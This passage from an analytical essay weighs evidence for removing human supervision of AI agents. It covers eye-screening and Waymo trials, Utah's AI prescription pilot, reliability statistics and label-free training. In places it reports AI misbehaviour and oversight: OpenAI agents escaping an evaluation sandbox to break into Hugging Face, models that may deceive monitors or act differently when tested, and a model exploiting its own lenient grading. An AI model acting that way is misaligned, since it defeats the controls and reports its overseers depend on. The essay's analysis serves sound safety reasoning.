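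An almost identical system had missed 3 in 100 diseased patients in the laboratory (97% sensitivity), compared with 13 in 100 in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop in sensitivity to a more demanding reference standard, less skilled photographers and a less selected group of patients. All three bring the test closer to what a clinic would need to know, which is why this camp wants field evidence.

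However, the trial did not include the later steps. The system sent its results to the research contractor and the clinic staff never saw them, so no patient's care depended on them. It was in effect a well-run silent trial. Based on this trial, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised use with no clinician reading the images, without the gradual withdrawal of supervision that the refund shop would go through. An eye specialist still examines everyone the system flags, but nobody examines the patients it wrongly clears, at least until their next screening.

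Measuring such a tool's accuracy does not show how it fits into a working clinic. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used a similar system. Social and physical conditions in the clinics affected the model's performance, the nurses' work and the patients. The American trial had removed some difficulties of this kind. The maker supplied eye drops to widen the pupil, which about a quarter of participants needed, and about a third needed at least one retry before the pictures were good enough. A nurse with a full waiting room may not have time for drops and retries.

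*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a later Thai study in which the model gave immediate referral recommendations for 7,651 patients while retina specialists checked every image. The model's accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%. Companies now routinely run such trials in eye screening. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of another system, with over 1,200 patients in all, though several of the researchers work for the company that makes it.

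### Cars without a driver

Driving is harder to dismiss as an easy case than eye screening, where the system has only three possible outputs. A car in traffic meets situations that nobody could list beforehand, and it has to respond to them immediately.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, removes the person behind the wheel in stages. First a specialist sits in the driver's seat, then the cars carry employees with no one in that seat, and then the public may ride. In July 2026 Waymo was preparing the employee stage in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. It was also testing a new Hyundai model with a specialist behind the wheel, despite its long driverless record in other vehicles. Waymo treats freeways as a separate stage. In Dallas, where anyone can already hail a ride on city streets, it planned driverless freeway tests before offering freeway rides to passengers.

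By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no driver. Waymo's *Safety Impact* compares them with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, and reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death and 82% fewer with any injury. The cars had about 3 serious crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used legally required crash reports, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculations. The analysis excludes freeways, and the cars haven't yet driven enough miles to judge deaths separately. Some human involvement also remains, since the cars can request help from remote staff in unusual situations.

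An independent study also found fewer crashes, but a smaller reduction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), looked at about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer with injuries. The crash rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. A study of Phoenix alone would have overstated the reduction in San Francisco, which is the argument for repeating a trial at other sites.

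The IIHS researchers also had to sort the crashes, and judged that only 22% of 736 on public roads with the automation engaged would normally have been reported to the police. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because other companies don't publish their mileage. They concluded that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion as it happens. The refund shop can calculate a rate more easily because it knows how many requests it receives, though an outside regulator might not have that number.

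None of this evidence existed when Waymo first let a car drive without anyone in it. The company says it decides whether a car is safe enough before each release, using a formal safety case that includes testing, rather than relying on its crash record. So even if a company withdraws supervision in careful stages, it has much weaker evidence for the safety of the first unsupervised trip than for the millionth. Staging can still limit the length of that first trip and the number of people exposed to it.

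### Utah's prescription pilot

The closest precedent to a refund agent began in January 2026, when Utah let the company Doctronic use a system based on a large language model to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The system talks to the patient and either recommends the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start new prescriptions, change treatment or handle controlled drugs.

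The plan looks much like steps 5 and 6. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the system's output before it takes effect for the first 250 patients, and afterwards for the next 1,000. Fortune (2026) describes the first stage differently, as 250 renewals for each category of medicine, with checks on 10% of cases later. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over many categories would leave very few in each.

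Utah started its pilot with little directly relevant evidence. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that a company study impressed the state's commerce department. In the study, the system reached the same diagnosis as human clinicians in four out of five urgent-care cases, and a matching treatment plan in 99%. But diagnosing a sore throat is a different task from noticing that someone should no longer be taking a blood-pressure drug. Utah sensibly began the pilot with a doctor approving everything.

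Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own, though the state has begun an independent review. The reviewers also saw the system's recommendations, whereas the readers in the eye trial judged each patient without seeing the machine's answer, and a doctor who starts from a recommendation may be slower to reject it.

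If the rates stayed the same, physicians would disagree with the system in about 6.5% of all cases. While physicians review each renewal first, these disagreements take up some time. In the next stage, with 1,000 patients and review only afterwards, about 65 renewals would reach a pharmacy before a physician objected. How serious that would be depends on the cases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says that Doctronic rated none of the disagreements reported so far above "minor-to-moderate risk", and that nobody has reported a serious safety incident. It also says that the pilot is still in its first phase, with a licensed clinician authorising every renewal, so Utah has no results yet from the part of the plan that removes this supervision.

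The pilot has a problem that no sample size would fix. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and it asked for a suspension, as ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether the system should have access to patients' existing health records. It compared the advantages of those records with the information that prescribers ordinarily have when they renew prescriptions. That is the right comparison if the aim is to match current practice, but it would have been better to decide on the comparison, and on who was entitled to a say in it, before the first patient took part.

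### How closely people supervise agents now

A staged trial starts with full supervision and removes it in steps, but people are already removing supervision in ordinary use, without a trial. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models.

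Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks this suggests that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but Anthropic also says that experienced users may just be attempting harder tasks.

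Each of these users is in effect doing step 5 alone, without a fixed model version, a comparison or an audit. Their trust may be well founded. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 a session. But Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and nobody held other conditions constant, so it doesn't follow that less intervention was safe.

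Across the other companies' agents, 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic calls this an upper bound because Claude classified the actions and sometimes wrongly labelled them as having human involvement. The share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, whereas it should rise if supervision is meant to increase with difficulty. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, but Anthropic's example of one is an email to a customer, which a refund agent would send routinely. Anthropic also lists sorting customer-service requests among the more autonomous uses, although customer service made up only a few per cent of the actions and programming nearly half.

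This means that the condition "with a clerk's approval" can change during the trial, because a clerk who has approved 300 correct drafts in a row may stop reading them. IIHS makes the same point about cars that steer themselves while a driver keeps watch. The task is monotonous, attention slips, and many drivers trust the system too much. The shop could test its clerks by adding a few drafts with known mistakes to the queue and counting how many they catch. Removing the clerks would be a serious step if they catch nine in ten, but would change little if they catch two in ten. The lower rate would also mean that the shop has been less safe than it thought for some time.

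Anthropic concludes that rules shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and should focus on whether people can notice trouble and intervene. Deliberately planting mistakes in the agents' work would show whether they can, which a written policy can't do. Anthropic sells these agents and benefits if people let them run, but that doesn't determine whether its argument is sound.

### Where the precedents fit badly

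The precedents all concern operation without direct supervision. None compares label-free training with training on human labels, so they support the second half of the trial but offer no precedent for step 4. The nearest evidence on the training method itself is still the Anthropic experiment described earlier, which involved no real users.

They also had outcomes that people could largely agree on. Readers can determine whether a retina shows more than mild disease, even if it takes three of them, and a crash leaves a report. There is no such test for whether a refund on day 34 is fair. Unlike retinas, customers also change in response to the system. If they learn that the agent is lenient about damaged parcels, more of them will falsely report damage, and the error rate from the silent run will no longer apply. In Utah, an outside team that deliberately attacked the prescription system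 found possible weaknesses, even though the state thought harm to typical users unlikely. A trial on ordinary customers would miss weaknesses like these, so the shop would need deliberate attacks as well as a random audit.

A trial's result is also harder to trust when the system can do many things. IDx-DR had one task, and its makers never claimed that it could find other eye diseases; it failed to flag 6 of the 11 people in the trial with a possible sign of glaucoma. A general model can write anything, and with the right tools it can do far more than pay refunds. The shop can restrict the agent to a single tool that pays up to $20 to the original card. That makes the trial's result more trustworthy but the agent less useful, and a company that wants an assistant for everything will find the restriction unattractive.

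The hardest mismatch is in timing. IDx-DR stayed locked throughout its trial, and when its maker paired a later version with a cheaper handheld camera, it ran a new study at eight sites. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that enrolment alone took from March to November 2023. Developers of language models release new versions every few months. A refund trial with a month of silent running, two months of random comparison and several more of gradual withdrawal could easily end after the developer has stopped offering the model being tested.

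Waymo deals with this by combining crash figures from every software release, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few in each to support a firm conclusion. It relies on a separate review to approve each new release. The shop could do something similar by running a new model over the stored requests from the silent month, then comparing it with the old one on a few thousand live cases. That would be quicker than starting again, but it assumes that the new model fails in roughly the same ways as the old one. That is reasonable for a small repair, but much less so when the developer has retrained the model from scratch. The shop may then have to choose between an older agent with a good record and a newer one that scores better on every benchmark but has no record.

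## The view that no trial can justify removing supervision

Even the older agent's good record may be too short. A trial that measures ordinary refund errors well gives almost no information about a failure that happens once in a million cases, and in a hospital or power station that may be the failure people most need to prevent. People who think no trial can justify removing supervision start with this problem. They also argue that some harm cannot be undone, and that a person should answer for a decision no matter how accurate the system is.

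### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails with the same probability *p* in every case, and no case affects another. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves open, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After an agent completes 500 tasks with no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.6%. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures in 500 tasks would be less than one in 20. The true rate may be far lower, but 500 tasks are too few to show it. At a million actions a day, a rate of 0.6% would mean 6,000 failures a day.

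If the trial has one failure, the bound rises to about 4.74 / n, which comes from setting the chance of at most one failure, (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to 5%. The table shows how many cases a trial needs and how long the refund shop would take to collect them at 10,000 requests a month.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure | Time for the shop, with no failures |
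|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 1 day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 3 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 25 years |

A "failure" here is an error such as a payment to an account that never bought anything. The shop could rule out a rate of one such payment in 10,000, although its panel would spend about 3,000 hours marking the cases, but it could not rule out a rate of one in a million. It needs far fewer cases to measure its ordinary 2% error rate.

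Whether a business needs to rule out such low failure rates depends on how often the system acts and how bad a failure would be. The best-known standard, from civil aviation, allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from a single system.

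The same reasoning applies to a widely used AI agent. If it takes a million actions a day, and its owner will accept a 10% chance of one catastrophe a year, it must cause a catastrophe in fewer than about one in 3.5 billion actions. Showing that would require about ten billion actions without a catastrophe. That is 28 years at the same pace, and the developer would have withdrawn the model long before then.

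### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Butler and Finelli, at NASA, worked through this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for a control system with at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that limit, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and the first failure among 10,000 copies running in parallel would take an average of 114 years.

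Repairing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The common bugs show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

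*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, used the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles as its baseline. By the same 3/n rule, a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Waymo's cars came close to that distance only in 2026, years after they began carrying passengers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. Showing that driverless cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

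But reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, and 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars do no worse than people on this measure. The test fleet could cover that distance in two months, so the problem is confined to rare events. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation and other tests, followed by pilot studies, under rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives. They don't conclude that driverless cars should stay off the road, and their position is closer to supporting staged trials than opposing them.

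Littlewood and Strigini ask a slightly different question, which is how confident an observer should be about what happens next. For someone with no prior opinion about a program that has run for *t₀* hours without failing, they derive the chance that it will survive another *t* hours:

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. To be more confident than this, an observer needs a reason beyond the test results. In one of their examples, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to expect a million hours without failure essentially has to believe in that figure before testing starts. A developer who claims a one-in-a-million failure rate after a few thousand tests is likewise relying mostly on something other than the tests.

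One candidate is the method that produced the system. If all *n* models trained with a method have been sufficiently reliable, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that the next one will be reliable too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, that chance is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next one will not be. So far, nobody has established very high reliability for even one model trained without labels.

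Butler and Finelli identify an exception that might help. If a system handles only one input a day in use, but a test takes a tenth of a second, testers could verify the one-in-a-billion standard in about 16 months. An agent can also work through stored requests much faster than customers send them. But Butler and Finelli warn that the tester must also determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. A program can check arithmetic, but somebody has to read the case to check a refund on day 34. Accelerated testing therefore works best on tasks that are easy to check, where label-free training already has most of its evidence.

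Engineers still try to measure software reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that this is possible in at least one meaningful case, but unlikely to be practical in all of them. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but also states that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

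### Why real cases count for less than the formula assumes

The 3/n rule assumes that each case is drawn independently from the work the agent will do later. Real trials rarely meet that condition. Suppose the shop writes 300 typical requests and produces 30,000 test cases by changing the names, dates and amounts. If the agent treats all the variants of a request alike, the shop has in effect run only 300 tests, and a trial with no failures rules out failure rates above 1%, not above 0.01%.

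Failures can also cluster in time. At a million actions a day, a failure rate of one in 10,000 averages 100 failures a day, but all 36,500 of a year's failures could happen on one day, when a bank changes the format of its messages and every copy of the agent misreads them. A three-month trial would have about a one-in-four chance of including that day. Copies of one model share its flaws, so they are more likely than a hundred clerks to misread the messages in the same way.

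Adding a second model to check the first doesn't necessarily solve this. Butler and Finelli examined the equivalent idea in ordinary software, where separate teams write versions of the same program and a majority vote decides the output. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

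An AI supervisor would have the same weakness. If an agent makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 cases and a checking model misses one mistake in 1,000, one case in a million should get past both, provided they fail independently. But if the two models learned from similar text and find the same cases confusing, the checker might miss half of the agent's mistakes, and one case in 2,000 would get past both. A long clean trial would not prove that the models fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two versions of a program fail together about 1,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, yet a tester who watched for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure.

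Littlewood and Strigini say that a bad repair can increase a program's unreliability without limit, so safety engineers can be sure of a fix only after another long period without failures. Each newly trained model would restart that wait. They also note that even the same operating system varies greatly in reliability between sites, and that nobody knows how to predict its reliability at one site from tests at another. Even at the same site, a trial would be a poor sample of a model's behaviour if the model recognised the test and behaved differently, as a later section discusses.

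### Harm that a trial cannot undo

A stopping rule keeps the damage acceptable only if the first failure is recoverable. The shop can recover from one payment to the wrong account. But if an agent deletes the only copy of a patient's records, stopping the agent protects other patients without restoring the lost records. A trial without supervision can reveal this kind of failure only after the harm is done.

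The fullest argument for keeping people in control is *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face. They divide systems into five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and when to stop, and at the highest it writes and runs new code beyond any limits its developers set. The researchers examine 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and find that the risks to people grow as users hand over control. For example, steps that each look harmless may combine to do damage, and an agent that writes its own code can get around a safeguard that its developers built for a narrower system.

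They also recall an incident in 1980, when American computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error by comparing one warning system with another. This is good evidence for a human check where a mistake could start a nuclear war. But the check depended on a second source of information and enough time to use it, and a clerk who approves drafts every few seconds lacks both.

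But Mitchell and colleagues define "fully autonomous" narrowly. An agent whose only tool refunds up to $20 to the original card doesn't meet their definition, even if nobody watches it. They favour systems that keep some human control, and they accept that the right amount depends on the task. Their evidence comes from research papers and product descriptions, and they don't measure how often agents at each level of autonomy do harm. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes a similar position. Neither paper makes a case for having a person approve every action.

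A test of AI agents has already led to an attack on a real company. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation and that OpenAI had supposedly isolated them. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxes (closed computing environments) alone to contain very capable models, a lesson it learned only after the attack.

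Defenders of trials can reply that a supervised trial reveals many failures before they do harm. Kalra and Paddock describe how test drivers take over when a crash looks likely, and engineers then work out what the car would have done. Similarly, a doctor can block a dangerous prescription and record it as a failure. This answers much of the objection if the supervisor notices the failure in time and the system would have acted the same way alone. But supervision doesn't reduce the number of cases a trial needs, and somebody has to supervise them all.

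Keeping supervision can cause irreversible harm too. More than 32,000 people died on American roads in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock warn that wrongly rejecting a safer car would prolong the danger from human drivers. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about robotic surgery, where people fail often enough that even a moderately reliable machine might reduce the risk. This reply is strong where machines would replace people who already make the same fatal mistakes, but much weaker where machines could cause a new kind of harm, such as thousands of copies of an agent making the same mistake at once.

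### Who answers for an action nobody approved

Suppose the refund agent closes an honest customer's account for suspected fraud. The shop can tell her that the agent makes this mistake only once in 10,000 cases, but this doesn't explain why it closed her account or who decided it should. If a clerk had closed it, she could have asked the clerk for reasons and a manager for a second opinion, and the shop could have disciplined a careless employee. A longer trial wouldn't answer her objection, because she isn't disputing the error rate.

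A company can be held responsible for a machine even if no person approves each action, just as a manufacturer is held responsible for a faulty brake. Kalra and Paddock suggest that developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability in pilot studies. The shop could make a manager responsible for the agent and for hearing appeals within a day. That would probably satisfy most people whose accounts were closed. It would not satisfy someone with an injury that money can't make up for, or someone who never finds out that a machine made the decision.

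Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. The required measures depend on the system's risks, setting and autonomy.

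The duty doesn't apply yet. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). An ordinary refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

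Article 14 supports the sceptics only in part. It requires that people be able to intervene, and a company can't avoid this duty by showing that its system has a low error rate. But it doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect, although certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features normally need two people to confirm a match. It also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch.

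### Supervision needs testing too

The case for keeping a supervisor assumes that the supervisor helps. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Requiring oversight can then make matters worse, because it gives false reassurance and lets agencies and vendors avoid blame for a faulty system. Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works and let the public review that evidence.

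Later evidence also suggests that adding a person can reduce accuracy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to lower performance when the AI alone was better, particularly in decision-making tasks, but to improve it when people alone were better.

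These findings show that a human check doesn't necessarily make a system safer, but they don't show that removing the check is safe. The experiments mostly measured average performance, and someone who overrules a few correct refunds each week may still be the only one to notice when the agent starts emptying the account. Poor supervision could also be a reason to give clerks more time and better information.

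One practical advantage of supervisors is that testing them on rare failures is much easier than waiting for an agent to fail. If the shop plants 100 rare mistakes and its clerks catch them all, the 3/n rule puts the share they miss below 3%. If a separate trial has shown that the agent makes such mistakes in fewer than one case in 10,000, then fewer than about three cases in a million would contain a mistake that the clerks miss. The shop could never verify a rate that low for the agent alone.

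This is the best statistical argument for keeping the clerks, but it holds only if the planted mistakes are about as easy to spot as real ones. The mistakes an agent makes after months of good work may also look right to a clerk.

### Evidence other than testing

Many industries that can't test for very rare failures use a safety case to decide whether to deploy a system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for the refund agent might combine the trial results with the payment limit, the audit and an explanation of how staff would stop the agent. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for developers of the most advanced models to explain why their systems are safe enough.

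On 28 September 2026 OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. The guidelines include tests in which models try to break out of their sandbox, tamper-proof records of what agents do, and a monitoring system that alerts a person and pauses the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only training, so they don't address whether a finished model can work unsupervised.

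By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to public release. It described several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. But OpenAI also said that it could not yet fully rely on alignment, a model's tendency to act as its developers intend, to prevent harm. It now monitors its frontier models in most settings, which commits it to continued supervision even if software does much of the monitoring.

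Littlewood and Strigini show that a long test without failures and a developer's good record together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. Layers of protection, like programs that vote, can fail together. If a sandbox, a monitor and the model's training each independently stopped 99 of every 100 harmful actions, only one in a million would get past all three. But an agent clever enough to escape the sandbox may also be unusually good at deceiving the monitor.

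A safety case is most convincing where it doesn't depend on the agent behaving well. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the software's surroundings so that it doesn't need to be extremely reliable. They cite guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so they add separate safety mechanisms. The shop's equivalent is a payment system that rejects any refund above $20 and stops paying at a daily limit. A programmer can check those few lines of code without running the agent 30,000 times, and the limits hold even if the agent has flaws that no trial would find. An agent that needs the open internet and permission to run its own code is much harder to confine this way, so the sceptics' arithmetic applies to it in full.

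## Do the gains of label-free training survive outside mathematics and code?

A $20 limit protects the refund shop however its agent was trained, but the shop has to rely on the training to make the agent's decisions fair. Optimists expect a method that works on mathematics to work on refunds too, and several 2026 studies test parts of that expectation.

### Sharpening what a model already believes

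He and colleagues analysed rewards that come from the model itself, either from agreement among its answers or from its confidence in them. They concluded that all these rewards have much the same effect of making a model more likely to give the answers it already favours.

The effect is easiest to see with majority voting. Reinforcement learning usually tries to raise the reward without moving the model too far from its previous behaviour. Let π(y) be the probability of response *y* before an update, r(y) its reward, and β the strength of the pull towards the old behaviour. The best trade-off gives each response a new probability

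π′(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means "in proportion to", so the results still need scaling to add up to 1.

Suppose β = 1 and the reward is 1 for the most common answer and 0 for any other. If the model gives the correct answer 60% of the time, the update multiplies 0.6 by *e* (about 2.72) to get 1.63 and leaves the other answers at a total of 0.4. After scaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, the correct answer has 1.63/2.03, or about 80%. If the model instead gives the correct answer 40% of the time and a single wrong answer 60% of the time, the wrong answer gets the reward and rises to about 80% while the correct one falls to about 20%, and further updates widen the gap.

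| Updates | Correct answer starts at 60% | Correct answer starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% |

A real training step goes only part of the way from one row to the next, but in the same direction. He and colleagues prove that if the most common answer stays the same throughout training, the model ends up giving it every time, whether or not it is true.

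They also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, on only three of them. On the other 22, training just made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred.

In another, more encouraging experiment, they trained the model separately on each of six problems where the highest reward mostly went to a wrong answer, and it began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. Training had made it more decisive in general, and its leanings on those two problems were correct. Label-free training can therefore improve results on new questions without adding any knowledge. This would help the shop only if the model's leanings about refunds were already mostly right.

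### Why the gains can collapse

Training for longer can undo the gains. He et al. trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using majority votes in one run and true answers in another. At first the two runs did about equally well on three sets of competition problems. Later, in the majority-vote run, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the decline.

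The researchers tried five label-free rewards and tuned four training settings. Performance eventually declined under nearly every combination, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced answers that were too short, because each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low average uncertainty produced repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and with self-certainty, the reward that Intuitor uses.

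How long the gains lasted depended mostly on the starting model. With majority voting, a Qwen model that had already been trained on example answers kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout training. In a comparable model without that earlier training, the share of correct rewards fell almost to zero by step 200, and a Llama base model failed by step 40. Changing the training settings could make models collapse sooner, but the order in which they collapsed stayed much the same. Across seven models, those that lasted longest also tended to gain most from ordinary training on true answers.

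He and colleagues therefore suggest using the time of collapse as an efficient way to choose a model for further training. They say that this requires no correct answers. But they define collapse as the point where reward accuracy, meaning agreement with the true reward, drops below 1%, so the measure as defined seems to need an answer key. The shop would have to mark some refund requests before using the measure.

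Training on 32 or 128 problems also avoided collapse over 600 steps, whereas training on 512 or more did not. Even when the vote was wrong on almost all of the 32 problems, the model improved on other tests. The researchers think that a small set changes the model's behaviour on those examples without changing it much elsewhere. A small set might suit a shop with a hundred typical requests, but all of these experiments used mathematics, where the Qwen models were already strong.

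The label-free Claude assistant described earlier may be less prone to collapse, because its reward came from a separate model rather than from its own changing confidence. He et al. did not test that design. A separate reward model would still pass on any mistakes in the labels it learned from.

They see more promise in external checks, such as running a program or verifying a proof, because these checks don't get worse as the model changes. Their own evidence comes from Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as using 3, 5 and 7 to make 22 (3 × 5 + 7). The model wrote a solution and then, when prompted separately, marked it right or wrong. Its marking became less accurate around step 200 as it began to exploit its own leniency, but accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%. The model's true success rate rose throughout, from just over 60%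 to more than 80% for a version already trained to follow instructions.

He and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The checker was the same model, and the less prepared version succeeded with only one of two wordings of the marking prompt. The method also depends on a sum being much easier to check than to find, which isn't true of a decision on a late refund.

Some developers change the form of questions in other subjects so that a program can check the answers. The Nemotron-CrossThink project, described by He and colleagues, collects questions on law, physics and social science from the web and turns them into multiple choice. This broadens the subject matter, but a client who asks a lawyer for advice rarely provides a list of options that includes the correct answer.

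### Three features that the usual tests lack

If label-free training strengthens whatever a model finds most prominent, it matters whether that is the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual tests make the truth too easy to find. In real data, the model may notice another trait more readily, most examples may be of one kind, and some questions may have no answer. Refund requests have all three problems: some customers are much politer than others, few are fraudsters, and nobody can prove what a fair decision on day 34 would be.

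The researchers built datasets with each feature and tested several methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. One method, a relative of ICM that needs less compute, had the model repeatedly label examples using its own earlier labels as context. Others used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), for instance, trains a probe on two versions of each claim, one followed by "yes" and the other by "no", to find a pattern that gives the two versions opposite and confident scores. CCS needs no labels, but the pattern it finds might be something other than truth.

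They also tested "easy-to-hard" methods, which use labels only for a simple task, such as saying which of two numbers is larger. They hope that what the probe learns about truth from this task will carry over to harder questions.

To test the effect of distracting traits, the researchers took pairs of solutions to GSM8K word problems, one right and one wrong, and added a remark that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers instead changed the punctuation of one solution, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy. Changing the tense had even less effect.

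The results on political statements were more worrying. The researchers took statements that the website PolitiFact had checked and asked in the prompt whether each was factually correct. With every method except combinations of one type of probe, the labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. This weakens the reply to the earlier poem example, that developers can make a concept prominent by naming it, because the prompt here did name factual correctness.

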